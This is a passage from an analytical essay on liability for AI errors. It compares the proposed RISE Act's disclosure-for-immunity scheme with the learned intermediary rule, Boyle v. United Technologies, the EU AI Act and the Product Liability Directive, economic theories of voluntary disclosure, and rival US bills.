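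The closest existing model for the bill is the learned intermediary rule. In most US states, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their doctors. Doctors know the patient and decide whether to prescribe, so they can weigh the risk better than a patient reading a leaflet can. Courts often apply the rule to prescription devices, but they have not settled how far it extends to AI.

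The rule protects manufacturers much less than the RISE Act would protect developers. The warning must be adequate, and a court can find it inadequate for omitting a danger the manufacturer should have discovered. An adequate warning defeats a claim about warnings but not necessarily one about a defective design. The rule also assumes that a doctor can reduce the risk, so some courts have refused to apply it to mass vaccinations, where no doctor considered each patient individually. Software that moves apparently normal scans to the end of the queue raises a similar problem, because it acts before any doctor looks at them.

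The RISE Act tries to fix a weakness in ordinary liability. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks. An internal report about a dosing error shows a jury that the company knew about the error, which may justify punitive damages. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability isn't enough and that government or neutral experts should check how developers investigate risks.

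The bill gives developers a good reason to disclose errors they already know about, because disclosure preserves their immunity. But the 30-day deadline starts only when a developer discovers an error, so the bill gives developers little legal reason to test for errors unless failing to do so would be reckless.

### Misrepresentation and disclaimers in contracts

A hospital that bought the dosing software might also sue over what the developer told it. *LLM let you down*, by the British law firm CMS, lists possible grounds, such as playing down known limitations, telling half-truths to reassure a buyer, or recommending uses beyond what the model can do. But the firm warns that such claims are hard to win. Vendors often limit or exclude their liability by contract, so a lawsuit may not be worth the cost.

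A contract cannot exclude liability for fraud, but it is hard to prove that a vendor knew a statement was false. CMS therefore expects buyers to rely on implied representations, which are claims the vendor's words or conduct suggested but did not state. Investors have made this argument about complex financial products, though they lost the case CMS cites.

Developers of the most advanced models frequently disclaim liability for the accuracy of the models' output, according to Pinsent Masons' *Supplier AI use ‘requires new approaches to liability and risk allocation’*. A supplier that builds on such a model may try to pass the same terms on to its customers. The law firm, writing about banks and insurers, advises buyers to ask for the supplier's terms with the model developer, and a hospital could do the same.

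The RISE Act would improve on these contracts by making a developer disclose something about its product in return for immunity, whereas a developer can write a disclaimer without revealing anything. But the bill is harsher on injured patients because it would stop them from suing the developer. A contract between a developer and a hospital does not normally do that, since the patient never signed it.

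### Boyle and the military contractor's defence

The Supreme Court set the conditions for military contractors' immunity in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot, drowned after his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia. His father sued the manufacturer and argued, among other things, that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards against the water pressure.

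The Court held, by five votes to four, that state law cannot make a contractor liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions are met. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the contractor must have warned the government about dangers known to the contractor but not to the government.

Justice Antonin Scalia explained that the duty to warn was necessary because a contractor would otherwise have a reason to hide risks. It might lose the contract if it disclosed them and would lose nothing by staying silent. Hegseth created a very similar incentive when he praised vendors who "have never raised" concerns about their models.

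Boyle sets a stricter condition for immunity than the RISE Act. It protects a contractor because officials examined and approved the design, whereas a developer under the RISE Act would be immune even if no professional had read its documents. The two are equally weak on testing, because both require suppliers to disclose only the dangers they know about.

The defence may not fit AI models well. The Pentagon can specify which way a hatch opens, but it doesn't normally specify how a commercial model tells a lorry from a tank. A developer that sells the armed forces its standard model may therefore fail the first condition, even if it disclosed the model's limits. If it meets that condition, its warnings must still convey the danger, and saying only that the model is "not reliable enough" may not be enough.

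### What European law requires

The European Union separates the duty to disclose from liability for harm. Its AI Act requires developers to describe their systems' limits, and its new Product Liability Directive lets injured people claim compensation even if the developer disclosed those limits.

Article 13 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI used to hire people or assess credit. Their instructions must state the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. This requirement is stronger than the RISE Act's because it covers foreseeable circumstances, so a developer cannot leave out dialysis patients merely because it never tested the software on them.

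Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. But in the trials, awareness alone did not prevent automation bias in the trained doctors.

Article 53 covers the step at which the Whisper warning weakened. It requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and to keep that information up to date. But most openly licensed models are exempt from this duty, and the European Commission's guidelines use a model that only transcribes speech as an example of one that is not general-purpose. Article 53 would therefore probably not have helped hospitals that bought products based on Whisper.

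The obligations in Article 53 began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. The original timetable applied Articles 13 and 14 to uses such as hiring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. On either timetable, neither article yet binds makers of AI medical devices.

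None of this applies to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army that buys a planning tool, or an intelligence agency that buys voice-matching software, must get the same information through its contract. A general-purpose model that the developer also sells to civilians is still covered.

The Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) notes that it extends strict liability to software and AI, so an injured person does not have to prove that the developer was careless. The patient with the wrong dose would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury. A court could order the developer to hand over evidence, and would presume a defect if the developer refused.

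According to the directive's preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer could therefore describe the dialysis error perfectly and still have to compensate the patient, though courts consider the instructions when deciding whether a product is defective. The developer also can't exclude this liability by contract. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so a hospital would have to recover its own losses another way.

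European law thus gives the developer a reason to fix the error as well as disclose it. It encourages candour less where the AI Act doesn't apply, because disclosure earns the developer no immunity. De Chiara and colleagues say the EU's withdrawal of a separate directive on AI liability has left it somewhat unclear who is liable.

### Would good developers disclose anyway?

An economic theory suggests that a law like the RISE Act might be unnecessary. Suppose four developers sell products that make errors in 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of cases. If none discloses its rate, a buyer will assume the average, which is 9%. The two best developers will then publish their rates to stand out. The average for the remaining two is 15%, so the developer at 10% gains by publishing too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and the buyer can infer that its error rate is high.

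Economists call this process unravelling. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for it. Buyers must be able to verify what sellers disclose, and disclosure must cost sellers nothing. The argument also assumes that sellers know their own error rates and that buyers notice when a seller doesn't disclose and treat that as a bad sign.

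AI buyers often can't rely on these conditions. They can rarely reproduce a developer's tests, and the vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed expected to lose something by disclosing. A vendor that withholds performance results doesn't stand out when so many others do the same, and a buyer such as the Pentagon may even prefer that vendors withhold them.

AI products also vary in more ways than the four in the example. A developer can appear open by publishing an excellent average while omitting results that matter, such as those for dialysis patients. Erlei and colleagues report a similar pattern in food labelling, where makers of healthier products often disclosed nutritional information voluntarily and others often did not. Mandatory labels made the bad features visible. But mandatory disclosure can have side effects. When governments published report cards on health care providers,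 some providers responded by avoiding high-risk patients.

Erlei and colleagues tested how people choose in such a market. They asked 330 lay participants to judge ten skin images, ten loan applications and ten hotel reviews. Participants could judge each case themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right about 90% of the time and bad ones about 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were bad.

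Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others also saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems had a high score because they did well in tests and badly in use. The score was a true but incomplete disclosure, like an impressive benchmark result. The more bad systems there were on the market, the less a buyer could trust a high score.

| Bad systems out of ten | Systems with a high score | Chance that a high-scoring system was good | Extra correct answers per ten cases when scores were shown |
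|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 good, 1 bad | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 4 good, 2 bad | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 1 good, 3 bad | 25% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Incomplete disclosure clearly helped when at least four of the ten systems were good. It didn't change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. It helped little in the worst market, where a high-scoring system was right only about 34% of the time. Participants there would have done better to answer for themselves, since people working alone are right about 55% of the time on such tasks.

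Another group in the worst market also saw whether each system's training data were good, so they knew for certain which one was good. They got about three more answers right per ten cases than people who saw only the systems' names. But they handed over only 58% of their decisions, although the good system was right far more often than they were, so many mistakes went uncorrected even with complete disclosure.

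The experiment is good evidence that even an incomplete required disclosure can help people choose. It can't show whether good sellers would disclose voluntarily, because there were no real sellers and the researchers decided what participants saw. The participants were also not hospital buyers, who can ask questions and run trials.

The RISE Act would change the theory's second condition by making disclosure profitable. Buyers such as hospitals could also simply ask whether a developer qualifies for immunity, without having to understand its model card. But the answer would be ambiguous because, as Kokotajlo pointed out, a company could accept liability and keep its specification secret. A hospital might sensibly prefer such a company, since the company could share the cost if a patient sued.

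### Who pays when the developer is immune

Critics can object that such immunity moves the risk to professionals. A doctor who follows the software's recommendation of a wrong dose would remain liable for malpractice, while the company that built the software would be immune. The patient may lose even more. If the doctor acted reasonably, perhaps because nothing suggested that the dose was wrong, the patient could not successfully sue anyone.

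Senator Cynthia Lummis says the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity" because developers must disclose their AI's limits to receive it. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), her office argues that disclosure would let professionals make informed choices about their tools, and that professionals already have a duty to check their work. It also says that differences between states' liability rules discourage investment in AI for professionals.

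This reply works for limits the developer has disclosed. If a hospital knows that the software doubles the dose for dialysis patients and a doctor prescribes it anyway, it is fair for the doctor and hospital to bear most of the blame. But the immunity also covers errors the developer did not disclose because it did not know about them. The doctor can't make an informed choice about those, and the trials give little reason to expect that doctors will reliably catch them.

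De Chiara and colleagues' economic model helps show when it makes sense to hold professionals liable. In the model, a professional uses AI to decide whether to do something risky, and can pay to check the AI's answer. The AI is always right when it is reliable and right half the time when it is not. If it is reliable in 80% of cases, 90% of its answers are right. If a check catches half of the unreliable cases, about 94% of the answers that pass are right.

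Liability gives the professional a reason to check the AI's output and the developer a reason to make the AI more accurate. The researchers find that the professional should be liable only when getting people to check is critical. Once the technology is accurate enough that checking adds little, the developer should be liable. They also find that when people get better at checking, the developer may invest less in accuracy. Disclosing weak spots can make people better at checking, so a law that relied on disclosure alone could slow the product's improvement.

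That result depends on users being unable to see how accurate the AI is. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier, who found that for ordinary products, making only users liable can work well if users can see how much the manufacturer has invested in safety and can afford to pay for any harm. The case for the RISE Act therefore depends heavily on whether its model cards would reveal a product's accuracy. Cards that only have to match those of industry peers probably would not reveal it.

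A narrower immunity would be easier to defend. It could cover harm from a limit only if the developer had clearly disclosed that limit to the hospital before the harm occurred and had run the tests that the advertised use plainly calls for. A developer that warned about the dialysis error on day 1 would be protected if a doctor ignored the warning, but a developer that had never looked for the error would not be.

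### Rival proposals

Other proposals in Congress would make it easier to hold developers liable. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers for defective design, failure to warn and breaking an express promise about the product, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). An organisation that deploys the AI could be liable for misusing or modifying it, but could ask a court to dismiss the case if the developer was available and able to pay. This would largely reverse how the RISE Act allocates risk. The AI LEAD Act had made no more progress than the RISE Act by August 2026, according to Steptoe.

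In March, Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) described a draft called the Trump America AI Act, which would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers take reasonable steps against harm. In October, Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan had drafted the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties (like the passer-by under the engineer's bridge) to sue AI developers.
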